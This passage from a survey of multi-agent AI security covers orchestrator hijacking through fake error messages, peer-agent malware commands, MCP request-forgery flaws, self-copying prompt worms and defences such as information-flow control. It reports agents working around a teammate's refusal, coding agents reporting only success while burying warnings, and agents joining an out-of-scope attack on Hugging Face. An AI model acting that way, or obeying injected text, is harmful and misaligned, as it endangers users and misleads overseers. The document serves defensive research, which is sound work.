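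Giving every model equal safeguards removes the reason to steer harmful requests to a particular one. If Mixtral had been as safe as GPT-4o in Zhang and colleagues' tests, rerouting should have left the rate of harmful answers near 10%. Equal safeguards do not stop rerouting from raising costs or lowering answer quality, and the operator has to pay for more safety training or for a filter in front of every model. Stronger safeguards may also block harmless requests. Bhatti and Vaddina found that, in a pool of 44 models, the one that gave the fewest harmful answers refused harmless requests at 1.62 times the median rate.

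Equal safeguards are harder to achieve among experts inside one model. *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) warns that safety training can make a model look safer by routing requests around unsafe experts without repairing them. It proposes keeping the routing fixed while repairing those experts. Fei and colleagues reduced Misrouter's success rate on AdvBench requests from 96% to 30% by giving the weaker experts extra safety training, and to 44% by using the safer experts more. They call both defences limited. The reductions are substantial, but a 30% success rate is still high, and the second defence can make the model less useful for ordinary work.

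An operator can prevent attacks on the choice of model by using one model for everything. If the router was meant to improve safety, dropping it may lose very little. When Bhatti and Vaddina tested such routers on kinds of request absent from their training data, the rate of harmful answers was only 0.7 to 3.1 percentage points lower than with a single model chosen in advance. Dropping a router meant to save money loses much more. At the prices used earlier, sending everything to the strong model costs 10 per query instead of 3.35, which is what the operator would pay under a successful cost attack.

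## Trust between agents

Agents that share a task have to act on each other's requests. Transitive trust arises when they do so without checking where a request came from. If agent C obeys agent B, and B has read text written by an outsider, the outsider may be able to command C.

Suppose a company deliberately separates its mail agent from its payments agent. The mail agent reads messages from strangers but can't make payments, which are handled by a payments agent that never sees outside mail. A fraudster sends an invoice with a notice that a supplier's bank account has changed. The mail agent summarises the invoice, includes the new account number, and asks the payments agent to pay. The payments agent receives a routine request from inside the company and sends the money to the fraudster.

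Separating permissions between agents fails when the agents act on each other's requests. Suppose each of five agents reads a different outside source and holds a different permission, such as making payments or deleting files. There are five routes from an outside source to a permission if no agent acts on another's requests, and 25 if every agent obeys every other. With all 25 routes open, an attacker can mislead the most easily fooled agent and use it to reach the permission that does the most damage.

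The payments agent is an example of a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks that authority. Norm Hardy introduced the term in 1988 with a story about a compiler, a program that translates other programs. The compiler could write to a protected directory because it kept usage statistics there. A user who had no permission to change the billing file in that directory told the compiler to save output under that file's name, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

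Hardy's compiler at least received its request directly from the user, whereas the payments agent receives its request from the mail agent, which has turned a stranger's text into its own message.

### What MCP and A2A carry, and what they prove

Two protocols let programs from different makers exchange such requests. MCP connects an agent to tools. The agent's application, called the host, gets a list of tools from an MCP server, then calls a tool by sending its name and parameters, such as a search term or web address. The server returns a result, which the model reads. A2A connects agents to each other. An agent publishes a description of its skills and the login it requires. Other agents send it tasks and messages and receive results.

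Both protocols can use ordinary web logins. Kale (2026), who builds agent systems on MCP, reports in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that MCP's revision of 28 July 2026 was designed around OAuth, a standard in which a service issues tokens that give their holders specific permissions. Kale argues that the revision also leaves more of the enforcement to the people who build and run the software at each end.

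A valid token shows that a request came from the mail agent and that the agent is allowed to make such requests, but it doesn't show where the agent got the account number. Every message in the invoice fraud is authentic. The mail agent sent the request, nobody altered it on the way, and a digital signature on it would be valid.

*Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026), a draft submitted to an internet standards body, identifies two assumptions behind MCP. The host relies on the server to properly limit what its tools can do, and the server relies on each call coming from an authorised host with vetted inputs. According to Syed, real systems often violate both assumptions. A language model chooses the parameters of each call, so anyone who can influence what the model reads can influence the parameters too.

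To show who was behind a request, the message would have to record the source of each part. The mail agent would have to state that the amount and account number came from the invoice, and that only the decision to pay invoices came from the company. Language models don't produce such a record, and reconstructing one afterwards is hard because any part of a model's output can depend on anything the model has read.

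### A false error message that hijacks the orchestrator

Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov showed in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (2025) that outside text can redirect a whole team of agents. They tested three open-source multi-agent frameworks (AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT) with near-default settings. For AutoGen, they tried three ways of choosing which agent acts next.

The attack uses the status reports that agents send each other. When a step fails, the orchestrator reads the report and looks for another way to finish the task. In the simplest version, a user asks what a file contains. The file contains a fake error message stating that it can be opened only by running it as a program. The file-reading agent passes this message to the orchestrator, which asks the code-running agent to solve the problem, and that agent runs the attacker's program.

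The table shows how often the attack succeeded when it began with a malicious web page and the program would have given the attacker remote control of the computer. Each figure comes from 60 runs across three styles of error message and two wordings of the user's request.

| System | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One orchestrator | 58% | 88% | 88% | 33% |
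| AutoGen, simpler orchestrator | 65% | 98% | 78% | 38% |
| AutoGen, agents in a fixed order | 73% | 100% | 73% | 60% |
| CrewAI | 62% | 43% | not tested | not tested |
| MetaGPT | 90% | 88% | 14% | 2% |

Triedman and colleagues give averages of 45% to 64% for the five systems, but the plain means of the rows are higher, from 48.5% to 76.5%. Results also depended on how the text reached the system. MetaGPT ran the program only 3% of the time when the text was in a local file. On AutoGen, the attack still worked 27% to 36% of the time when a web page showed the text only as a picture. In a separate test on CrewAI, the attack made agents collect a user's personal details and send them to the attacker in 3% to 65% of runs.

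The GPT-4o results show most clearly that a multi-agent system can be unsafe even when a single model is safe. When the researchers directly asked systems built on GPT-4o to run harmful code, none did, but under the hijacking attack the same systems ran it 58% to 90% of the time.

Sometimes an agent refused, but the system went ahead anyway. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to produce the harmful program. The file-reading agent then wrote one itself, with a comment warning against executing it, and the code-running agent executed it. In a CrewAI run, the orchestrator reasoned that running the file might be unsafe and decided to read it safely. It tried this on a dummy file, noticed that it wasn't the file the user wanted, then returned to the original and ran it. In several other runs, the coding agent put warnings in the code but reported only success, so the orchestrator told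 it to go ahead.

An orchestrator built to work around failed steps can treat an agent's refusal as another failed step and work around it. Triedman and colleagues describe individual runs in which this happened but give no rate, so it is unclear how common they are. The models they tested date from 2024, and newer ones may recognise a false error message more often.

### Commands from a peer agent

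*The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways a command to install malware can reach a model. Either a user typed the command, the model retrieved a document that contained it as hidden text, or one agent read the document and asked another agent, which had access to the computer's terminal, to run the command. Of 18 models, 17 (94.4%) ran it at least once when a user typed it, 15 (83.3%) when it came from the document, and all 18 when it came from another agent.

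The 100% figure is less alarming than it sounds, because the researchers tried six versions of the attack up to three times each and counted a model as vulnerable if any attempt succeeded. A model could resist 17 attempts out of 18 and still count as vulnerable. If we count each version separately, the attack worked on roughly 80% of the combinations of model and version when it came from another agent, compared with 75% from a user and 60% from a document.

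The difference is much larger for models that were otherwise careful. The table shows, for some of the models, how many of the six versions worked.

| Model | Typed by a user | Hidden in a document | Passed on by another agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models treat other agents as trustworthy and apply weaker safety rules to them than to people. The experiment doesn't establish this, because the wording changed along with the sender. The typed and hidden versions surrounded the command with urgent demands to obey, which a careful model might recognise as an attack, while the first agent passed on only the command. A user who typed the bare command might have had the same success.

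The setup was also artificial. The researchers built the applications themselves and made sure that the agent would retrieve the malicious text. In the main tests, they gave the second agent a full terminal and told it little more than to complete tasks efficiently and securely. They then repeated the attacks on three models, giving the second agent a tool meant only for checking network connections. The peer attack failed on all three because the second agent picked out the network address and ignored the rest. It worked on all three again when the agent had a search tool whose options can start other programs. An agent's permissions therefore matter at least as much as its trust in other agents.

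Newer models are good at resisting open pressure from a teammate. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a scripted teammate who kept pushing the model to take a shortcut that could cause harm. The five flagship models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic passed 93% to 98% of these tests, while the three weakest open-weight models passed 56% to 69%. Even models that did well against one difficult teammate approved more unsafe actions in larger teams, where several members pushed together. These tests are only weak evidence about transitive trust, because an open argument for a dangerous shortcut is easier to recognise than a harmful request that looks routine, such as one to pay an invoice.

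### Agents in teams check less

A misled agent does less harm if another agent checks its work. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found that agents in teams are less likely to make such checks than an agent working alone. They gave the same jobs to a single agent and to a team of one project manager and eight programmers that all ran on the same model. There was no attacker, and all the agents were cooperative.

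One job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient on average. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. The 100 test patients included 28 with sepsis, so a program that caught 95% of them had to treat at least 27 people, at an average cost of at least $1,445. The agents could not meet both targets, so they had to choose how much safety to give up to save money.

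Teams of agents caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than single agents did. The gap was about 59 percentage points with Claude Mythos Preview, 36 with Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 1 with Sonnet 4.6 and 5 with the older Opus 4.1. More capable models don't always have larger gaps, since Mythos Preview had the smallest one on another task.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to check whether the whole program was safe. When they found a problem, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or leave it to someone else. Group chats and reviews by other agents didn't reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system and give everyone a written safety specification.

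These results don't show how teams respond to an attack, but the same habit of considering only one's own task would probably help a fraudster. A payments agent with this habit has little reason to check why a supplier's account number has changed.

### Flaws in deployed MCP servers

In October 2026, Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent researcher who signed the MCP draft as Syed, announced that five organisations had fixed the same type of flaw after he reported it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*, names them as Google, JPMorgan Chase, Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate (DINUM) and the Indonesian city of Tangerang.

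An MCP server is vulnerable to server-side request forgery if it contacts web addresses supplied by an agent without checking where they lead. If the server can reach systems inside the organisation's network, anyone who can influence the agent may be able to reach them too. The agent delivers the attacker's request, and the server acts as a confused deputy by using its own network access on the attacker's behalf.

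JPMorgan's server for searching documentation had two tools that fetched pages. One checked the address against a list of approved sites, while the other fetched any address it received. JPMorgan had adapted the component from an Amazon Web Services project that never fetched an address supplied by the caller.

Google's public advisory credits Mohiuddin, which independently confirms his account of its case. The flaw affected versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0 of Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases, and version 1.5.0 fixed it, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты научились заражать друг друга командами через доверительные связи MCP* (Antipov, 2026). The evidence for the other four fixes, and for the medium severity rating of JPMorgan's flaw, is Mohiuddin's own account. He also says that five US federal servers, including one for veterans' claims, still have unresolved problems.

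According to NIST's *CVE-2026-14540 Detail* (2026), the US government's record of the flaw, Google rated it 8.0 out of 10 (high) and knew of no exploitation. Shodan's *Vulnerability Details CVE-2026-14540* lists a score of 6.1 on an older version of the scale and an estimated 0.1% chance of exploitation. Antipov also mentions a flaw, rated only 2.7, that let an attacker insert data into a query in an MCP server from the security company Rapid7.

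Mohiuddin had argued in May that the problem was structural and predicted that teams that shared no code would all make the same mistake. He considers the five fixes confirmation. They support his argument, but request forgery is an old problem in web software, so some cases would be likely in any large group of new servers that fetch addresses. A BlueRock Security survey, cited by the security company CloudSEK, is better evidence that the problem is widespread. It found 36.7% of more than 7,000 MCP servers vulnerable to request forgery.

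All these flaws lie between an agent and a tool. Mohiuddin's draft also describes an attack that spreads between agents, which he calls protocol pivoting. A planted instruction makes one agent call an internal service through MCP. That agent then delegates a task through A2A to a second agent, which inherits the first one's trust and negotiates with an outside service under its identity. The draft suggests further analysis of this attack and reports no test of the full sequence, so the October fixes confirm only that the first step is possible in real software.

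### Demonstrations and real attacks

Other confused deputies have appeared in released products, mostly in demonstrations by security researchers. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Manifold Security used another browser extension to take control of Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. The assistant ran certain built-in tasks when the user clicked but didn't check that the click was genuine, so the other extension could forge a click and make the assistant read the user's e-mail.

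Akamai found a more basic flaw, rated at the maximum severity of 10.0, in an MCP server for the Apache Pinot database. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-49257* explains that the server by default accepted calls from anyone who could reach it and ran them with its own database credentials. An attacker could therefore use all of the server's permissions without having to mislead a model.

According to CloudSEK, the first confirmed malicious MCP server outside a laboratory was postmark-mcp in September 2025, a package with hidden malicious code. The attack came through a component that users installed, not from one agent commanding another.

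Wu and colleagues report that in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test found a way to communicate and joined an attack on the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, even though they had recognised that the attack was outside the scope of the test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, attributed this partly to "a general inclination to help their 'peers'". The incident is good evidence that agents can follow each other into harmful actions in practice, but it did not involve an outsider's text passing through one agent to command another.

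### A new class of flaw, or ordinary prompt injection?

Triedman and colleagues argue that hijacking an orchestrator is a new threat because it targets the decision about which agent acts next, whereas prompt injection usually targets one agent's reasoning. Their attack uses status reports that exist only because the agents need coordination. Three known prompt-injection texts they tried on the same systems succeeded at most 1% of the time. Mohiuddin similarly argues that defences that treat MCP and A2A separately don't address an attack that crosses from one protocol to the other.

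However, a false error message that a model obeys also fits the usual definition of prompt injection. Triedman and colleagues designed their text for teams of agents and compared it with texts others had written for different targets, so the gap may partly reflect better wording. They also call their attack an instance of the confused deputy problem. Lupinacci and colleagues call their attacks combinations of known techniques, and NIST lists Google's flaw under the ordinary category of server-side request forgery.

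A single agent that read the invoices and made the payments could also fall for the fraudster's invoice, so the basic weakness doesn't depend on having several agents. But that agent would have the fraudster's text in its context when it decided whether to pay. Any doubts it had about a file would also still be in its context when it decided whether to run the file. When one agent reports to another, the report can leave out both the original text and the doubts. In the terms of *SoK*, this suggests that teams amplify prompt injection rather than create a new kind of flaw.

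The difference still matters for defence. A developer who treats the attack as ordinary prompt injection might filter the outside text that the mail agent reads but leave the payments agent unprotected because it receives only internal messages. Antipov concludes from Mohiuddin's work that developers should instead treat messages from other agents as untrusted input and authorise sensitive actions separately.

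It is unclear how much teams amplify the problem. Triedman and colleagues didn't test their false error message on a single agent with the same tools, and Lupinacci and colleagues changed the wording as well as the sender. A better experiment would give one agent both the document and the terminal, then divide the same work between two agents without changing the wording of the command. In some runs, it could also label the command as text from an outside document. If the second agent refused the labelled command much more often, the main problem would be that agents lose track of where instructions come from.

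## Instructions that copy themselves from agent to agent

Each agent that obeys a self-copying instruction passes it on to other agents. In the invoice fraud, the fraudster's request went from the mail agent to the payments agent and stopped there, because the fraudster had not asked the payments agent to send it further. In a self-copying version, the fraudster would also tell each agent to put the same text into its own messages, so the request could reach agents the fraudster does not know about. Researchers call such an instruction a worm, after the computer programs that spread in the same way.

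A worm spreads even if the agents have no opinion about its content, and they may pass it on during an unrelated task. False beliefs also spread among agents, as in the opinion model of group discussions, but agents repeat those because they accept them.

### When an outbreak grows and when it dies out

*Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes this kind of spread with a model from epidemiology. In each round, all agents pair up at random, and one agent in each pair asks a question that the other answers. An infected questioner infects a clean answerer with probability β, but answerers can't infect questioners. Each infected agent recovers with probability γ per round, for example because the harmful item drops out of its memory.

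Let c be the infected share. In any pair, the questioner is infected with probability c and the answerer is clean with probability 1 − c. There are half as many pairs as agents, so

dc/dt = βc(1 − c)/2 − γc

At the start, almost no agents are infected, so 1 − c is close to 1 and the infected share c grows at a rate of β/2 − γ. If β is at most 2γ, the outbreak dies out. If β is larger, the infected share settles at 1 − 2γ/β, where new infections equal recoveries.

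Suppose there are 1,000 agents, β is 0.8 and γ is 0.1. An infected agent asks the question in half of the rounds, so early on it infects 0.4 others per round, or four over the ten rounds it stays infected on average. The outbreak levels off at 750 infected agents, with 75 new infections and 75 recoveries per round. If γ rises to 0.4, an agent stays infected for only 2.5 rounds on average and infects at most one other, so the outbreak fades.

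Large populations offer little protection in this model. Gu and colleagues calculate that, with β = 1 and no recovery, infecting a billion agents takes only about 14 more rounds than infecting a million. Their equation treats time as continuous, which slightly overestimates the growth rate. Counting in whole rounds gives about 17 more rounds.

### The simulations of 2024

Gu and colleagues tested the model on agents that run on LLaVA-1.5, a small AI model that reads images and text. Each agent kept an album of images from recent chats. The researchers altered one image so that agents tended to pick it from the album, show it to their partners and produce a fixed harmful sentence. By round 24, at least about 98% of the 256 agents were producing that sentence.

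In the largest simulation, with a million agents, the image reached almost all of them before round 32. The researchers had placed it in 1,024 albums at the start to save computation. According to the equation, starting from a single agent would have taken at least 14 more rounds. Text instructions infected no agents in these tests.

In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) got instructions to spread among agents running on GPT-4o. In teams where each agent saw only part of the earlier conversation, an instruction rarely got past the second agent unless it copied itself. They also simulated towns whose inhabitants chatted in random pairs. A self-copying instruction reached everyone in about 5 turns in a town of 10 and about 11 turns in a town of 50.

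These agents recalled only three memories at a time, chosen partly by how important a model had rated them. Unless the infectious text also tricked that model into rating it highly, the agents stopped recalling it and the infection died out after three turns.

### Files that agents read at every start

Many newer agents keep their standing instructions in files and load them whenever they start. A worm that gets into such a file comes back after every restart. In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested this on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant with more than 40,000 active installations. They ran unmodified copies of OpenClaw on an isolated network, using five language models. They counted an attack as successful only if the worm entered the start-up file, carried out a command after a restart and passed itself on.

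The worm succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials, ranging from 40% with Kimi-K2.5 to 84% with Minimax-M2.5. In all 90 further trials, it was still in the file after five restarts. These agents never recover by themselves, so γ in the equation depends entirely on how often someone cleans them.

The researchers then let the worm travel through chains of up to five hops, using Minimax-M2.5, the model that was easiest to infect.

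| How the worm travels | Success per hop | Average chain length |
|---|---|---|
| In an add-on that agents recommend to each other | 96% | 4.8 |
| On a web page that agents link to | 86% | 4.1 |
| In text that each agent writes out again | 74% | 3.0 |

An adapted version of the attack succeeded 57% of the time on Hermes Agent, a separately developed framework, compared with 91% for add-ons on OpenClaw. Hermes scans add-ons before installing them and loads their full text only when needed, which hindered the attack but didn't stop it.

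In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, Zha and Wang (2026) attacked three other agent frameworks, which they leave unnamed while the developers prepare fixes. Agents on these frameworks run on a schedule and read a file of pending tasks, so a worm in that file can spread without human action. The worm travelled three hops within each framework and three hops in a chain that crossed from one framework to another. The evidence is weaker than for OpenClaw because Zha and Wang tested only two lightweight models and report which chains succeeded but not the success rate of each hop.

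How often an instruction spreads depends heavily on which file it is in. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, had agents meet in pairs for short chats and wiped their conversations afterwards. An infected agent infected its partner 55% of the time if the instruction was in its start-up file, but only 17% of the time if it was in an ordinary file. Agents with the instruction in an ordinary file usually didn't bring the subject up.

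### How well the model fits real networks

In a simple version of the threshold from Papadopoulos and colleagues, a worm tends to spread when an infected agent meets more than 1/p others, where p is the probability that a contact leads to infection. That means two contacts if p is 55% and six if it is 17%. A single message in a group channel can reach that many agents. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, estimate from published injection rates that a channel read by ten agents is enough for an outbreak, even with the most resistant leading model in one benchmark.

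Contacts are rarely random, however. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulates private assistants that never communicate directly. A worm enters one assistant's memory from a document, gets into the next document that assistant writes, and infects whichever assistant reads it. In groups of 30, each assistant infected early on infected 1.3 to 2.1 others on average, but 53% of infected assistants infected none, and the most infectious fifth caused 69% of the transmissions. The number of infected assistants rose by about one every two time steps rather than exponentially, because clean assistants seldom came across an infected document. One document kept infecting readers for 41 time steps. Models that pair agents at random therefore overestimate how fast a worm spreads through shared files, and they don't capture how long an outbreak can last.

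Real networks also mix different models. Gu and colleagues found that an even mix of two models didn't stop their image from spreading, but they had prepared the image for both. For most of their instructions to perform an action, Papadopoulos and colleagues had a language model repeatedly rewrite the text and keep the versions that spread best on Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as Haiku, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune. A few immune agents are not enough to stop an outbreak. In the case where each infected agent infects four others, at least three quarters of the population would have to be immune.

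Text can also change as agents summarise it. In one of Papadopoulos and colleagues' chains, a message about the rights of AI systems lost its position on rights and kept only a custom of treating the next mind as real. The weakened messages often spread as well as before, so rewording may remove a worm's purpose without stopping its spread. Attackers can limit these changes by having agents copy the text exactly. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, the attacker runs an outside service that inserts a fresh copy into each document.

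Software that stores messages word for word helps copy the attacker's instructions. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes tests of Morris II, a worm that spreads through e-mail assistants. Over 20 hops, its success rate stayed near 100% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell to 64% with Gemini 1.5 Pro.

None of these experiments included people who might notice something odd. Zhang and colleagues accept that human observers and ordinary message traffic would slow their worm. The size of this effect depends on the deployment, since a person may read every message in a small team chat but none from an agent that runs at night.

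### What has happened on public platforms

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that had tens of thousands of active agents at its peak, is the best place so far to look for real outbreaks. According to a risk assessment cited in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, 506 posts with prompt injections aimed at AI readers appeared there within 72 hours. Papadopoulos and colleagues found several attempts at self-spreading messages on the site, but no evidence that any had been very successful.

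In experiments on a local copy of Moltbook, the method that had produced successful worms for private chats failed. Agents were more suspicious of social media posts and were distracted by unrelated ones, and reposts diluted the message. The researchers achieved moderate spread only on Gemini 3 Flash, with a script that directly overwrote the agent's start-up file.

The pattern of contacts on Moltbook may also have hindered worms. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) reports that 85.9% of first contacts between autonomous agents came from new posts in the feed, and that agents returned each other's comments far less often than people do on human networks. One post in the feed can reach many agents, but an attack that requires several messages to the same agent has little chance to succeed. The study also traces most of the site's dramatic content, such as manifestos and new religions, to agents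 that showed strong signs of human prompting. A theme that seems to spread from agent to agent may therefore come from their owners' prompts.

*Share-Borne AI Virus* also cites a report from OpenAI that injections that copied themselves into e-mails, files and Slack messages emerged while the company was training its models against attacks. OpenAI saw no effect outside simulated tools. Publicly known cases so far include attempts and laboratory successes, but no large outbreak. This offers only limited reassurance about workplaces, because agents there have more reason to trust a shared file than a stranger's post.

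### Keeping the spread below the threshold

Cleaning infected agents raises the recovery rate γ, but operators may have to do it very often. Zhang and colleagues projected an outbreak among 40,000 OpenClaw agents, each with five contacts per cycle. If operators cleaned 5% of infected agents per cycle, about 95% or more of the population would stay infected. Cleaning half per cycle would still leave 37% to 58% infected, depending on the model. With one contact per cycle instead of five, cleaning half would end the outbreak.

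The projection is probably too pessimistic, because it uses success rates that allow the worm up to three attempts, each with up to eight messages. The worm succeeded against Kimi-K2.5 40% of the time overall but only 22% of the time on the first attempt. With the lower figure, the same formula gives an infected share of about 7% instead of 37% when operators clean half of the infected agents. But cleaning an agent's memory doesn't help for long if infected documents remain in circulation.

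Warnings lower β, but the size of the effect varies widely between studies. Papadopoulos and colleagues added a paragraph about self-spreading ideas to agents' instructions, which made the agents almost completely immune, even to messages evolved to overcome it. Some warned agents persuaded infected ones to delete the worm. Zhang and colleagues' strongest warning reduced their worm's success rate only from 65% to 37%. Their worm could also arrive in an add-on, and once it was in the start-up file, the model often gave it the same authority as the warning. A warning takes little effort to add and is worth including, but developers shouldn't rely on it.

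Software can also check text before an agent stores it. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, a classifier that looked for instructions from someone other than the user caught every infected memory from the main attack. It also flagged 4 of 24 harmless memories that resembled instructions.

Two controls built into OpenClaw show that stopping a worm's harmful action is different from stopping its spread. One restricts which commands an agent can run. The other, a sandbox, runs the agent in a temporary environment and discards any changes to its start-up files.

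| Control | Worm enters the start-up file | Command runs | Worm passes itself on |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 71% | 76% |
| Restricted commands | 75% | 0% | 70% |
| Sandbox | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Agents with restricted commands still spread the worm but appear uninfected. The sandbox stops the worm completely, but it also prevents the agent from saving legitimate changes to those files. Zhang and colleagues examined publicly posted OpenClaw configuration files and found the sandbox enabled in none of the 82 they could read, though these may not be typical of private installations.

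Zha and Wang propose a more selective defence, RTW-A, which targets the point where stored text re-enters an agent. A worm that persists in files needs an agent to write text from an untrusted source into a file, and an agent to load that file later and then do something risky, such as messaging another agent. RTW-A labels the file as untrusted when it is written and blocks any agent with risky permissions from loading it. If an agent has to read untrusted text from outside, it loses those permissions afterwards.

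Zha and Wang prove that no worm can complete the three steps if the software checks every such read and the labels never get lost. The proof holds mainly because the rules forbid the steps outright, so in practice the protection depends on applying the labels without gaps. They tested RTW-A on only one framework, where it blocked every attack they had demonstrated.

They also report that ordinary work continued, but give no measurements of delays or wrongly blocked actions. The rules could disrupt work considerably, because they treat everything an agent writes after reading outside text as untrusted. For example, a mail agent that had just read a genuine invoice could not ask the payments agent to pay it until something other than the model had cleared the request.

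## Limiting the damage from one compromised component

Poisoned models can pass safety tests, filters miss attacks, and agents follow instructions they should ignore. A designer can therefore assume that an attacker will eventually control some component, and ask what that component could still do. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes the aim as making trust in the model unnecessary. Even a perfectly backdoored model can't send a secret over a network connection that the surrounding software doesn't provide, or delete a file it can only read.

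Software outside the model has to set such limits because, as Zhou and colleagues point out, nothing inside a current model enforces the boundary between instructions and data. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) compares this with SQL injection, in which attackers typed database commands into web forms. Developers solved that problem by fixing each command's structure before inserting the user's text, so the database could never run the text as a command. Natural language has no grammar that would allow the same fix inside a model.

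### Three measures applied to one payment

Least privilege means each agent has only the permissions its task requires. Provenance means each message carries a verifiable record of its origin, such as a digital signature or a list of the sources behind each value. Under information-flow control, data carries labels for its source and sensitivity, and code rather than the model controls where the data may go.

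Least privilege limits what an agent can do, regardless of what it has read. Provenance supplies facts that information-flow control needs, though it doesn't block anything by itself. *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a 2026 survey, explains that with these facts, information-flow rules can depend on a value's origin and use as well as its content.

Suppose a company handles invoices with three agents: a reader that opens outside e-mail, a drafter that prepares payments and a payer that carries them out. A fraudster posing as the company's caterer could attack in several ways.

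| What the fraudster tries | Least privilege | Provenance | Information-flow control |
|---|---|---|---|
| An e-mail tells the reader to make a payment itself | Stops it, because the reader has no payment tool | Misses it, because the e-mail needs no forged message between agents | Stops it if the rules cover the reader's own tool calls |
| A forged message to the payer carries the drafter's name | Misses it, because the payer is allowed to pay | Stops it, because the signature is wrong | Stops it only if the forgery gets no trusted label |
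| A false account number passes from reader to drafter to payer | Misses it, because each agent does only its own job | Signatures miss it; a record of sources reveals it but doesn't block the payment | Stops it, because account numbers may not come from e-mails |
| The invoice overstates the amount | A spending limit caps the loss | Misses it, because the amount really does come from the invoice | Misses it, because amounts may come from invoices |

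*Trident* (2026) proposes a system of this kind and works through a similar case. Its payment rule accepts an account number only from the company's supplier records. No trusted record contains the amount, so the rule takes it from the invoice and caps it at $5,000. A false invoice can still make the company overpay a supplier or pay the wrong one, but the money can only go to a supplier already in the company's records.

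### Planning without reading the data

CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) divides an agent's work between two models. One model receives only the user's request and trusted descriptions of the tools, and writes a program containing every step (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, 2026). The other model reads outside data but has no tools. The software that runs the program tracks which values depend on outside data and checks each tool call against a policy. To pay an invoice, the program might fetch the e-mail, have the model without tools extract the amount, look up the supplier's account and send the payment. Text in the e-mail can change the extracted amount but can't add a step to the program.

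CaMeL's developers tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and chat tasks. According to Narisetty and colleagues, it completed 77% of tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and blocked every attack it was designed to stop. It used about 2.8 times as many input tokens as the undefended agent.

The fixed program isn't enough to stop attacks without the policy checks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes a rerun in which the user asked CaMeL to follow the instructions in a file. The planning model wrote a loop that read each instruction and called the matching tool, so whoever wrote the file controlled which tools were called. With the checks off, 138 of 141 attacks in another category also succeeded on one model. With the checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks.

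*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system built at Microsoft that lets the agent plan one step at a time. FIDES gives the planning model a variable name in place of untrusted text. If the next step depends on whether an e-mail contains a meeting request, a separate model without tools reads the e-mail and can answer only yes or no. The date and the list of participants stay hidden until the calendar tool receives them. If the planner reads the whole e-mail instead, FIDES labels the planner's context untrusted, and the policies then block actions such as payments.

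On AgentDojo, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary GPT-4o agent without policy checks, and none succeeded against FIDES with the checks on. Costa and colleagues had applied the untrusted label to every field that an attack in the benchmark used. The result therefore shows that enforcement works when the labels are right, but not how often an administrator would label fields correctly.

The rules also blocked many legitimate tasks. On average across the four groups of tasks, the ordinary agent completed 84% without the rules and 42% with them, while FIDES completed 50% with them. The fall from 84% to 50% is large, though Costa and colleagues call the loss modest. A stronger model, o1, used the hidden variables better and raised FIDES's score on travel tasks from 41% to 68%.

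### When the e-mail decides what to do

A user might ask an agent to do whatever the caterer requests in an e-mail. No program written before the agent reads the e-mail can do this. Only 20 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks depend in this way on what the agent reads, so *Trident* introduces ReplanInject, a set of 45 tasks, 43 of which do.

In their system, the planning model never sees untrusted text. It asks another model questions that have a fixed set of possible answers, and the software counts how much information the answers carry. A yes-or-no answer carries 1 bit. An answer that picks one of three suppliers carries log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Together they allow 2 × 3 = 6 combinations, so an attacker who controls the e-mail can steer the agent into at most six different courses of action. In general, if the administrator allows β bits for answers and σ bits for reports of success or failure,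 the attacker can choose among at most

2^(β + σ)

courses of action. The researchers proved this and checked the proof by computer, under the assumptions that the labels are right and that nothing bypasses the software.

The bound is loose in practice. The typical ReplanInject run used at least 19 bits for answers alone, which allows more than 500,000 courses of action. The researchers also set the budgets too high to take effect in their main tests, so they credit the results to the hidden text, the policies and the user's approval of unusual actions.

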